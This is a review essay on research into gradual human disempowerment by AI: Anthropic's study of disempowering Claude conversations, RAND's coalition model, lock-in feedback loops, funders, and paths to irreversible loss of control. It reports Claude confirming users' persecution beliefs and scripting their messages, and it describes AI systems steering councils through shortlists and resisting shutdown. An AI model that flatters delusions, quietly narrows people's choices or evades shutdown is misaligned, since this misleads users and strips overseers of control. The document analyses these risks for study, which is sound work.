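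The conversations took place on Claude.ai, the consumer site, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as coding help, or in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe for each kind of distortion. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected would count as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would count as severe. The software grouped summaries of similar conversations so the researchers could see common patterns without reading the chats.

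Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

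Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (9.5 per cent in Anthropic's chart), but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Sharma and colleagues also found that rates rose with four "amplifying factors": the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI system, dependence on it and treating it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

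The researchers found that users mostly asked for the judgements that put them at risk. In one group of conversations, people described being followed or plotted against, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. In another, people asked what to write to someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Claude's more common faults were agreeing too readily and sounding certain about things it couldn't know, such as what another person was thinking. It rarely invented facts. Conversations about false beliefs usually got worse as they went on, because the user built on each confirmation.

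### When people notice

Sharma and colleagues found signs that a person had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, a person had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted. These people often regretted it at once, and one said "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. Sharma and colleagues consider both figures likely lower bounds, because someone who regrets following the advice may never come back to say so.

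User ratings show the same difference. Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs up or down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that used only these ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore miss many of the people who were most misled.

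Developers also use ratings to train models, often through a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited such answers, kept the 360 most likely to get them, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, but it also means that ordinary training of this kind may not remove the problem. Their grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

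### Is it getting worse?

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues measured the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

Part of the rise came from people talking more about risky topics such as relationships, but the rate within those topics also went up. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although it happened over several months.

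The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about simple failures and 30, or 3 per cent, have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the same 30 conversations make up 4.3 per cent of the remaining 700. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from effects like this, so the trend is weak evidence that conversations with Claude became more disempowering.

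### How far to trust the rates

Sharma and colleagues checked the method by comparing Claude's ratings with human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Small errors also matter more when events are rare. If the software wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the flagged cases. The software may also miss real cases, since the first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. It also labelled some conversations as treating Claude as an authority when the user was ordering Claude to call him "Master". Sharma and colleagues said their method gives a broad picture, not a precise measurement.

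The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude distorts people's judgement more than the alternatives do. For example, a friend who hears one side of a breakup may also call the other person a narcissist, and someone who thinks the police are following him can find people on an internet forum who agree.

The output of Sharma and colleagues' study is partly checkable. They published their classification prompts, so a rival company could run them on its own conversations, but outsiders can't rerun the original study because Anthropic can't release the transcripts.

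### From one chat to a whole society

Situational disempowerment differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues feared. Suppose the resident in the forest example learns the facts, makes up her own mind and writes her own comment, but the council ignores her because it no longer depends on her taxes or her work. She has lost her influence, yet the study would record no disempowerment. Conversely, a man who sends his girlfriend a message he regrets still has his job and his vote. Sharma and colleagues wrote that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

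The claimed link is competition at work. Before people compete with AI systems that act alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If the people in those teams let the AI system make their value judgements, their output may not reflect human values, but they may still win because they are faster. An editor who lets an AI system decide which stories matter could publish far more than one who decides for himself. As such teams took over, more and more important work would follow value judgements that no person had really made.

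This is plausible, but the study's data do little to support it. It found the highest rates in private life and low rates at work, about 1.2 per cent for business and finance and 3 per cent for legal and government matters. Those rates may understate the problem, because the classifiers look for people handing over decisions that are visibly about values. An AI system that drafts a routine hiring policy also makes choices about fairness, which a reader of the transcript may not notice. To test the link, researchers would need to compare the decisions of teams that use AI with those of similar teams that don't.

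Sharma and colleagues also think the effects of single conversations can add up. Someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs, and may make the next decision under those circumstances. The researchers saw only one conversation at a time, so the obvious next study would be to follow the same users for months, with their consent.

### Measuring who can decide

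Groups make most of the decisions that concern Kulveit and colleagues. Moon and Boudreaux's RAND model of such decisions, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), uses social choice theory. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would end that power.

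Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. For example, in a hypothetical seven-person council that decides by majority, any four members can decide, so there are 35 minimal coalitions of four members each.

If a seven-member council automates two members' work and abolishes their seats, any three of the remaining five can decide, so fewer people need to agree. Moon and Boudreaux call this disenfranchisement.

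Suppose instead that AI enfranchisement gives AI systems three of the seven seats. Four votes still win and there are still 35 minimal coalitions, so the first two measures stay the same. The third changes a great deal, because only one of the 35 coalitions is now entirely human. If the AI systems vote together, they need only one person's vote to win, while the four people can win without AI votes only if they all agree.

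The third mechanism, agenda control, changes the options put to a vote and leaves the voters unchanged. Suppose the council again has seven human members and must choose one of ten ways to spend a grant, but an AI system first cuts the ten to a shortlist of three. Assume for simplicity that all seven members rank the ten options in the same order. With the full list, they would choose their favourite. If the system shortlists the options they rank eighth, ninth and tenth, they will unanimously choose the eighth. The system can get the council to choose any of the members' top eight options by listing it with two they rank lower, but it cannot get them to choose either of the bottom two.

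The system has more power when council members disagree. Suppose three members like one option best and the other four like it least. It would lose to any other option by four votes to three in a two-way vote. But if the system lists it with two options that split the four opponents evenly, and the council counts only first choices, it wins with three votes to two for each of the others. A runoff between the top two would prevent this, because the four opponents would unite. A runoff would not help in the case where everyone agreed, because all the good options were gone before the vote.

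In both cases, the council's records show seven human votes. Neither a rule requiring human voters nor a count of how often members overruled the AI system would reveal the problem. To detect it, an auditor would have to check which of the original ten options the members could still have chosen. Even all seven members voting together could not have chosen any of the seven options that the system removed.

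Committee chairs have always had the power to choose which options members consider, but members usually know who the chair is and can replace him. An AI system could draw up the lists for thousands of councils at once. Boudreaux said in an interview published by RAND that he now writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A council could do the same with little effort by having its members list their own options before they see the shortlist, though this would only protect against losing options they could think of themselves.

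Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A jury that must be unanimous fits this description too, because only all twelve jurors together can decide. An auditor would therefore have to check who belongs to the minimal coalitions as well as how many there are. Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might never regain control from a coalition of AI systems: the systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations at once would be expensive and complicated.

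RAND recommends minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elections, military decisions and critical infrastructure, and that organisations test whether they could go back to human decision-making. The second recommendation is easier to check. For example, a tax office could switch off its AI system for a week and count how many cases the staff settled correctly. A minimum level of participation could fail in the same way as the council's vote, because people can be present without having a real choice. Boudreaux said the team was developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could apply to each new model.

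Counting coalitions also requires deciding what counts as one AI system. If three copies of the same model hold seats on a council, they may be better described as one member with three votes. *The Artificial Self*, which shares three authors with the preprint, studies this kind of question. People have one body and one continuous memory, but an AI system can be copied, simulated or returned to an earlier state, so it could identify with a single conversation, with the underlying weights or with something in between. The paper argues that these self-models affect behaviour, and that human concepts such as self and intent need careful translation before they fit AI. According to a reader's summary, *Literature Review*, its experiments found that changing where a model draws the boundary of its identity can change how likely it is to act harmfully as much as changing its goals does. The work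 is more about AI systems than about people's influence, and it does not measure any loss of that influence. It is relevant to the original concern because firms and governments full of AI would behave differently depending on whether each copy treated itself as a separate employee or as part of one larger actor.

### Can a society talk itself into a false belief?

The RAND model takes voters' preferences as given. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* what happens when AI also shapes what voters believe. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. The researchers suspected that this loop would make beliefs more uniform and could entrench false ones, which they called lock-in.

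In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes her own observations, which are accurate on average but noisy, and also reads the AI system's estimate. She treats that estimate as independent evidence, although the AI system based it partly on her observations, so she counts them twice. The AI system then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone.

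Whether this feedback loop does lasting damage depends on the number of people (*N* − 1, where *N* includes the AI system), the weight λ₁ that the AI system gives each person's estimate, and the weight λ₂ that each person gives the AI system's estimate, where 1 means as much as her own. Each pass through the loop multiplies the influence of an earlier belief by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues proved that if this product is at most 1, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer.

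With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product of the three numbers is 0.81. An echo shrinks to 12 per cent of its original size after ten trips, and new observations correct the early errors. If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the echo grows to 6.7 times its original size after ten trips. It keeps growing exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady pace.

A small difference in trust therefore decides the outcome, and with 100 million users even weights of about 0.0001 would be enough for lock-in. The result is less alarming if trust depends on the size of the group, and Qiu and colleagues note that it probably does, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI system averages what its users believe, then λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and the product reduces to λ₂. Lock-in would then require people, on average,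 to trust the AI system more than their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues found few conversations in which people openly did so (severe cases were about 1 in 3,900), though people can defer without saying so. The model also leaves out some things that would pull beliefs back towards the truth, such as fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain without learning it from people.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which opinions were expressed in words instead of numbers. They gave 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions on one of four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, had betrayed her ideals by not retiring. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that they took for an expert but that only summarised the agents' own views.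 Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Opinions on the other topics also ended near one extreme or the other.

This simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in among language models that are told to trust an authority. It is weaker evidence about people, who hear from many sources and keep learning new facts. The agents and the authority were also copies of the same model, so they may have converged partly because they had the same leanings. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to introduce new evidence while the agents are still consulting the authority, to test whether the agents can revise their beliefs.

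### Looking for the loop in real conversations

For evidence about people, they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site that gave access to OpenAI's models. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general at the top to specific at the bottom. Two concepts about abortion law would meet low in the tree, while one about abortion and one about inflation might meet only near the top. The higher up two randomly chosen concepts tend to meet, the more diverse the conversations are. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

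Over the whole period, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, and the mixed results do not clearly support the idea that talking to AI makes people's concerns more alike.

They also looked at what happened when the site switched to a new version of a model. If the new version had learned from more recent human data, the loop should strengthen and diversity should start falling faster from that date. Other influences usually change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches they could examine, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them.

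A separate analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to rule out a change in who was using the system as the explanation. All six versions of this test pointed towards less diversity after the updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Even a clear bend in the trend would not show that training on human data caused it. A new version may also refuse more questions or be better at coding, which could change what people use it for. Nor would a narrower range of topics in people's messages show that their beliefs had narrowed, let alone that they held false beliefs nobody could dislodge. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. They suggest experiments in which a browser extension changes what a chatbot tells a random half of its users, and they think AI companies are best placed to run larger ones.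 Others can already rerun their analysis because WildChat is public, an advantage over the Claude study.

### A planned index

None of these measurements shows whether a country's citizens have more or less influence than last year. Douglas asked for such indicators in 2025, and Duvenaud has since described a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would define and track how much agency people are losing over time. He listed it among several early-stage projects, so it was a plan with no results to assess.

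The designers of an index of human influence will have to decide how to weight very different components. Suppose that over a decade the share of income going to workers falls by 10 per cent, while the share of government decisions that a person reviews rises by 10 per cent. An index that gives income 70 per cent of the weight and review 30 per cent would fall by 4 per cent, while one with the weights reversed would rise by 4 per cent. Existing indices of democracy have the same problem and are still useful, partly because researchers can use their components separately. Publishing the components would matter even more here, since nobody yet knows which ones track influence.

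*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already gathers indicators of AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems, along with news about gradual disempowerment. It monitors AI's influence, which is easier to observe than how much influence people still have. AI and human influence can rise together for a time. Boudreaux said AI had in many ways increased his own agency, since he could now build apps and simulations he had never expected to be able to make.

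### Forecasting with models that know only the past

An index would show a loss of influence only after it had begun. Duvenaud also described work on historical language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date, such as 1950. An ordinary model is hard to test on the past because its training data covers what happened. Researchers could ask a 1950 model about 1970, compare its answers with the record, and use the results to judge how far to trust present-day models' forecasts of the effects of different policies.

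This kind of test would suit gradual disempowerment, because people often overlook slow changes while they are happening. For example, about a third of American workers belonged to unions in the early 1950s, and about a tenth do today. A model trained on text up to 1950 could estimate how likely such a decline was. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 predictions to which it gives a 70 per cent probability should have come true.

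Later information can easily leak into the test. A book from 1940 may carry a foreword from 1985, and if the training text includes it, the model has been trained on information about the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. The questions can also reveal later information, because the people writing them know which developments turned out to matter. Someone in 1950 might not have thought to ask about union membership. There is also far less text from before 1950 than from the internet era, so a historical model may forecast badly because it is weaker, which would be little evidence of what a modern model could do.

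Comparing policies is harder still. A government that wants to know whether taxing AI profits would preserve its citizens' influence needs two forecasts, one with the tax and one without. Researchers can check only the forecast for the policy the country adopted. They could partly get round this by studying places that were similar until one changed its policy, such as neighbouring American states with different labour laws, and using the model to predict how they would diverge. When Duvenaud described historical models, they were, like the index, at an early stage and had not yet been shown to forecast social change.

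## Funders, research groups and training programmes

Work such as Duvenaud's planned index needs staff and steady funding, but few paid posts are dedicated to gradual disempowerment. Most groups that study it existed before the preprint and took it up alongside other subjects. Funders spend much more on related questions, mainly how AI will affect jobs and incomes.

### Older groups

ACS Research (Alignment of Complex Systems), part of Charles University in Prague, is the research group most closely associated with the subject. Jan Kulveit co-founded it after working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Jan Kulveit*, his profile at MATS, a training programme where he is a mentor. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, published by CTS at Charles University, lists Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the preprint with Kulveit, as a member of the group.

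The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was an early backer of ACS. Longterm Wiki's grant database records $58,000 from the fund in July 2023, under the entry *General Support of ACS*. ACS has since advertised for a "Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow", one of three kinds of post described in *ACS is hiring*, which pay between $80,000 and $300,000 a year on one- or two-year contracts. At those rates, the 2023 grant would have paid one fellow for between ten weeks and nine months, though ACS has had other funders.

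The fellow might build economic models, study history or work on the theory of many interacting agents. The other two posts are about the psychology of language models, including how they see themselves and how ideologies spread from one AI system to another. The advertisement warns that some of the group's topics "don't have great feedback loops". Someone who models how states will treat citizens they no longer need may not learn for decades whether the model was right, and the contract lasts two years at most. That is a reason to favour projects that can be tested quickly, such as the negotiation experiments that ACS cut back for lack of money.

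Duvenaud holds a chair at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the Vancouver workshop. He told the institute that the task now was to find people with the relevant expertise and "begin building a new field of research". He used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated alignment. University groups without such a connection to an AI company may have to rely on public data.

The Meaning Alignment Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation were also active before January 2025. The institute ran its moral graph trial in 2023 with funding from OpenAI. Both groups want people to have better ways to express what they want, which would be useful even if the disempowerment argument is wrong.

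The Windfall Trust started as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The original plan was a trust that would pay out income from AI, first to the poorest people and eventually to everyone. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Deric Cheng, who writes its newsletter, describes its purpose more broadly as "guiding society through the AI economic transition". In 2026 the trust received a grant to expand its national working groups on economic policy and start an international one.

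### Groups that started after the preprint

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, launched publicly after the preprint came out. Someone asked at the time whether it would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A member of staff said that it could, and that two colleagues were fairly worried about the scenario, but gave three reasons for being less convinced:

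- People would probably see the bad versions coming and stop them, especially with advanced AI to help.
- The likelier versions might be alien without being particularly bad.
- Where the outcome would be bad, it seemed hard to change the course of history.

The questioner replied that foreseeing a social dilemma doesn't get anyone out of it, and that it is a mistake to ignore a problem on the assumption that others will deal with it if it is real. From a funder's point of view, the third reason seems strongest to me, because it applies even to someone who accepts the whole argument.

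The same staff member thought that belief in the scenario would strengthen the case for a single international AGI project over competition between companies and countries. Douglas's example of a national laboratory shows what citizens could lose under such a project.

Forethought later interviewed Douglas about the subject on its podcast. Its best-known work is an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on a related danger, which explains how a small group could use AI to seize power.

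Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, founded Workshop Labs to act on their argument for keeping people economically relevant. AHA Labs aims to limit the effect of gradual disempowerment on high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses and military calls. It argues that science still has no reliable way to measure the process, and it plans to study how people and AI systems fail together. It would add most by measuring teams at work, which neither Moon and Boudreaux nor the study of Claude conversations did.

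### The money nearby

The largest sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Early in 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, resilience to AI and community programmes. In May it committed an initial $250 million to the economic part of this work.

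*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, covers some of the same ground as the gradual disempowerment paper, though it never mentions disempowerment. Siddarth and Zaremba want to measure whether the gains from AI go to workers, firms, consumers, governments or owners of capital, and they note that workers may lose bargaining power if labour's share of income falls. They plan to support people through job losses and to test new taxes, public wealth funds and simulated economies of many AI agents. Tax rates or payments could adjust automatically, for example when labour's share drops. They also want to give citizens "real voice" in the institutions that shape economic change.

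Siddarth and Zaremba want people to have durable claims on growth, and cite Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The fund's history shows how much such a claim depends on politics. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans were still able to make the dividend an election issue. Kulveit and colleagues feared that this kind of pressure could stop working, and a better payment formula wouldn't prevent that. The programme would address their argument most directly by funding research on what makes a government keep paying.

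The Foundation's budget also gives a rough comparison with technical safety work. A week after the economic programme, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience. Model safety gets only part of that money, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. None of these four areas is about structural risk. The economic commitment is nearly twice as large, but it is a pledge, while the resilience grants are almost ready to go out. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the Foundation now considers this "only one part of the puzzle".

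Even a small share of this money would noticeably enlarge the field. One per cent of the $250 million, or $2.5 million, would pay eight ACS fellows for a year at the top of the advertised range, or 31 at the bottom. Shallow Review estimated that the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff worked on hierarchical agency and related topics.

OpenAI itself gives much smaller grants. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, shared among 14 projects chosen from more than 400 responses. That is about $71,000 in cash each for six months' work, with results due in 2027. The Windfall Trust's working groups are one of the projects. Three others could produce evidence on people's influence:

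- Yonsei University will test whether AI can help assess how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. It plans to release a pilot dataset and the rules for coding it, so others could check the scores.
- Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments, and compare the results with what households did under earlier policies.
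- The Tax Foundation will analyse how AI could shift public revenue between wages, profits and capital gains, which is the shift that the preprint expected to weaken citizens.

Researchers who take this money will be studying either a company that pays them or one whose success makes their funder richer. A finding that governments should tax AI companies heavily would be awkward for either kind of funder. OpenAI says it wants the projects to challenge its assumptions, and outsiders will be able to judge that claim when the results appear.

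The Future of Life Institute comes closer to naming gradual disempowerment in a call for work on AI and the concentration of power, where it warns of "our near-total disempowerment or even our extinction". But that passage describes uncontrolled superintelligences quickly taking over existing systems and pursuing their own objectives, the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues set aside. The institute also wants people to rethink institutions and incentives, so a project on gradual disempowerment would probably fit.

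Other funders are interested more broadly in who makes decisions about AI. Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* cites a finding that 55 per cent of American adults want more control over how AI is used in their lives, and introduces Humanity AI, a set of grants meant to give the communities most affected by AI the greatest say over it. Grants to community groups could help people use the influence they have today, but the disempowerment argument is about whether they will keep that influence.

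Duvenaud told Wiblin that ordinary research on loss of control was still massively underfunded, and that the question of how to align a civilisation was even more so, but "way harder to make progress on". He also said that nobody opposes better institutions, so work on them is not neglected in general. He thinks the neglected part is redesigning institutions with language models as a tool and on the assumption that the whole outcome is at stake. A funder could accept all of this and still give the next dollar to technical safety, where it might achieve more.

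### Why not just switch the machines off?

Training programmes bring newcomers into the subject at low cost. One programme, MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), pairs trainees with established researchers. Four of the preprint's six authors mentored Gideon Futerman there in the summer of 2025. His interim summary, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), addresses a gap in the preprint. If AI systems obey their owners, people could presumably shut them down when things go wrong, so the loss of influence might not be permanent.

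Futerman assumes that researchers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and never try to prevent it. Developers might not always use the method, and a system might still get in the way of a shutdown by accident. He then describes eight ways in which people could lose their influence for good:

- **The people with the switch.** Control may end up with a few of them, such as the board of a fully automated company. Or they may give it up because they have come to believe that AI systems deserve moral concern, or because they fear that a rival will trick them into a shutdown.
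- **The AI systems.** Competition may lead someone to build a system that seeks power. Laws may give AI systems a right not to be shut down. AI systems may also come to dominate culture and persuade people that disempowerment is fine.
- **The wider system.** Society may depend on AI so heavily that a shutdown would be a catastrophe. Firms that ever use the switch may lose to firms that never do. People may never coordinate well enough to stop together.

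The last two routes work as a pair, which Futerman compares to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each company would do best to let the others shut down their AI systems first, take their customers, and shut down later.

He also suggests that selection could produce systems that resist shutdown although nobody wants them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of AI systems are hard to turn off. Each year owners retire 20 per cent of the ordinary systems but only 10 per cent of the hard-to-stop ones, and replace them with copies of the survivors. The ratio of hard-to-stop to ordinary systems then rises by an eighth every year, and after 39 years about half of all systems are hard to stop. If owners did this every month at the same rates, it would take 39 months. The process depends on owners not testing whether a system is easy to turn off before they copy it.

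Two of the eight routes fit the question badly. Futerman defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of any meaningful influence over civilisation. In one route, a board can still shut down its AI chief executive, so the board keeps a great deal of influence and power is concentrated among people. In the other, someone builds a power-seeking system, which is the familiar takeover scenario reached less directly. The routes that depend on cost, competition and coordination add something new, because they could lead to disempowerment even if every off switch worked.

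David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, objected in the comments that the idea of disempowerment assumes people have control that they currently lack. In a liberal democracy, he wrote, even a large majority of citizens can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, let alone quickly. Companies already ignore laws, and so far that has had little to do with AI. David Krueger, one of the mentors, replied that AI continues a line of technologies that process information and model people, and that these already help turn money into influence. He added that he sees gradual disempowerment as a continuation of historical trends, whereas Duvenaud stresses the break that comes when people become redundant. The existing record of lobbying and marketing is therefore evidence about the future on Krueger's view, but may mislead on Duvenaud's.

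The post states the problem more precisely than the preprint does, but it doesn't offer a checkable output. Another commenter suggested going further by working out how many AI systems a society can have, and how varied their aims can be, before human influence becomes unstable.

### A model that can only go down

Sahoo (2026) wrote *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* as a fellow of MARS, a mentorship programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The paper includes a model and argues that AI systems built to attract attention would worsen policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden risks. Officials would move from one outrage to the next and hand more decisions to AI to keep up, and the experts who could have planned ahead would leave. Eventually nobody would be able to challenge the AI system's recommendations.

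In Sahoo's model, human capacity shrinks by 8 per cent a year times the share of decisions that AI makes, and by a further 9 per cent a year if people don't use that capacity. Officials who delegate everything lose 17 per cent a year and have about 3.5 per cent of their original capacity left after 18 years, the model's central estimate of when the loss becomes irreversible. Registers that let people contest decisions delay that point to about 25 years, and prevention budgets that politicians can't divert delay it to about 38.

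Sahoo tried slower and faster rates of decline. Capacity always reached the point of no return, after 8 to 50 years, and Sahoo took this as a sign that the result is robust. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, and it must eventually fall below any threshold unless officials delegate nothing and stay in practice. Changing the rates only changes how soon this happens. If an institution instead rebuilt 5 per cent of its original capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 29 per cent even with everything delegated, or about 59 per cent if it rebuilt 10 per cent a year. The interesting question is whether either level is enough to challenge an AI system, and Sahoo settles it by assumption. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms leads to recovery, which this equation can't produce on its own.

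A more basic problem with the historical evidence is that its percentages don't match total federal spending. Sahoo sorted American federal spending into prevention and crisis response, and found that prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 per cent "of total federal spending". Those figures imply a total of roughly $175 billion in both years, but the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $6.8 trillion in 2024. The percentages may refer only to the budget lines that Sahoo classified, but the paper doesn't include the data needed to check this. In any case, AI made few of the government's decisions in those years, so the figures could at most show that crises crowd out prevention without AI.

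Sahoo's list of warning signs is more useful than the simulation, and it answers Douglas's request for indicators more directly than most later work. It includes how much faster AI systems make recommendations than people make decisions, how long prevention experts stay in their jobs compared with emergency response experts, and how often people challenge AI recommendations. The last is ambiguous, since challenges would also become rarer if the recommendations got better. A government could look up job tenure in its personnel records now, before AI makes many of its decisions, to have a baseline for later comparison.

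## How alignment researchers and AI companies responded

Researchers such as Sahoo took gradual disempowerment as given and looked for ways to detect or prevent it. People already working on other dangers of AI first had to decide whether it was part of their job. Google DeepMind decided in April 2025, three months after the preprint, that gradual disempowerment was mostly outside the scope of its safety work.

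### Naming the risk and leaving it out

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sorted the ways AI could do severe harm into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately causes the harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend, and in mistakes it does so without realising. Structural risks arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

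The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and staged release, already deals with them well. They left out structural risks because the category is much bigger, each risk often needs its own approach, and the remedies often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create. They knew the subject well, as the co-authors include Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the category in 2019, and Krier, who wrote the essay on bargaining through AI agents.

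AI companies affect how much influence people keep when they decide who may use their best models, whether outsiders may retrain them, and whether their products assist workers or replace them. They can't rewrite tax law or reform a parliament. Shah and colleagues offered one contribution, which is that if developers can train a model towards any chosen target, governments can regulate models by standards that are hard to state exactly. For example, a law could require an AI financial adviser to act in the client's interest, and developers could comply, but this helps only where a government wants such a law.

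The plan also relies on AI improving fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research, which lets them test each model and catch new problems early. Shah and colleagues warn that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to making all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. That is sensible for a danger like deception. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, reaching the same point smoothly is dangerous too. Every model along the way can pass its tests while its buyers replace another group of workers, because tests of what a model can do don't measure its effects on the people whose work it does.

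Shah and colleagues' safety plan includes handing some work over to AI. People will find it hard to supervise systems more capable than they are, so the researchers expect to use AI for part of the oversight and perhaps for part of the safety research.

### Is it a separate danger?

Greenblatt said he couldn't form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment after comparing it with misalignment. Against misaligned AI, he often favours making systems more useful early, while they are too weak to get round safety measures and less likely to be badly misaligned. He couldn't see why doing the same for people working with AI would help much against gradual disempowerment.

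Gradual disempowerment may be an awkward subject for researchers trained on the problem of deceptive AI. A deceptive system becomes dangerous at roughly the point where it can outwit its overseers, and researchers can use the time before then. But the incentive to replace people grows whenever AI becomes more useful, so it has no obvious starting point.

Douglas replied that the remaining disagreement probably came from deeper assumptions that would be hard to resolve in a comment thread. He guessed that he put more weight on AI's effects on society and thought the eventual form of AGI was easier to influence. Neither changed the other's mind, but they better understood where they differed.

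*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more precise objection. Its author had not heard of any version of the threat that disempowers everyone instead of concentrating power in a few people, doesn't depend crucially on misalignment, and is about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. The author therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those other risks. The one version the author considers distinct involves AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and it resembles Christiano's older scenario, "going out with a whimper".

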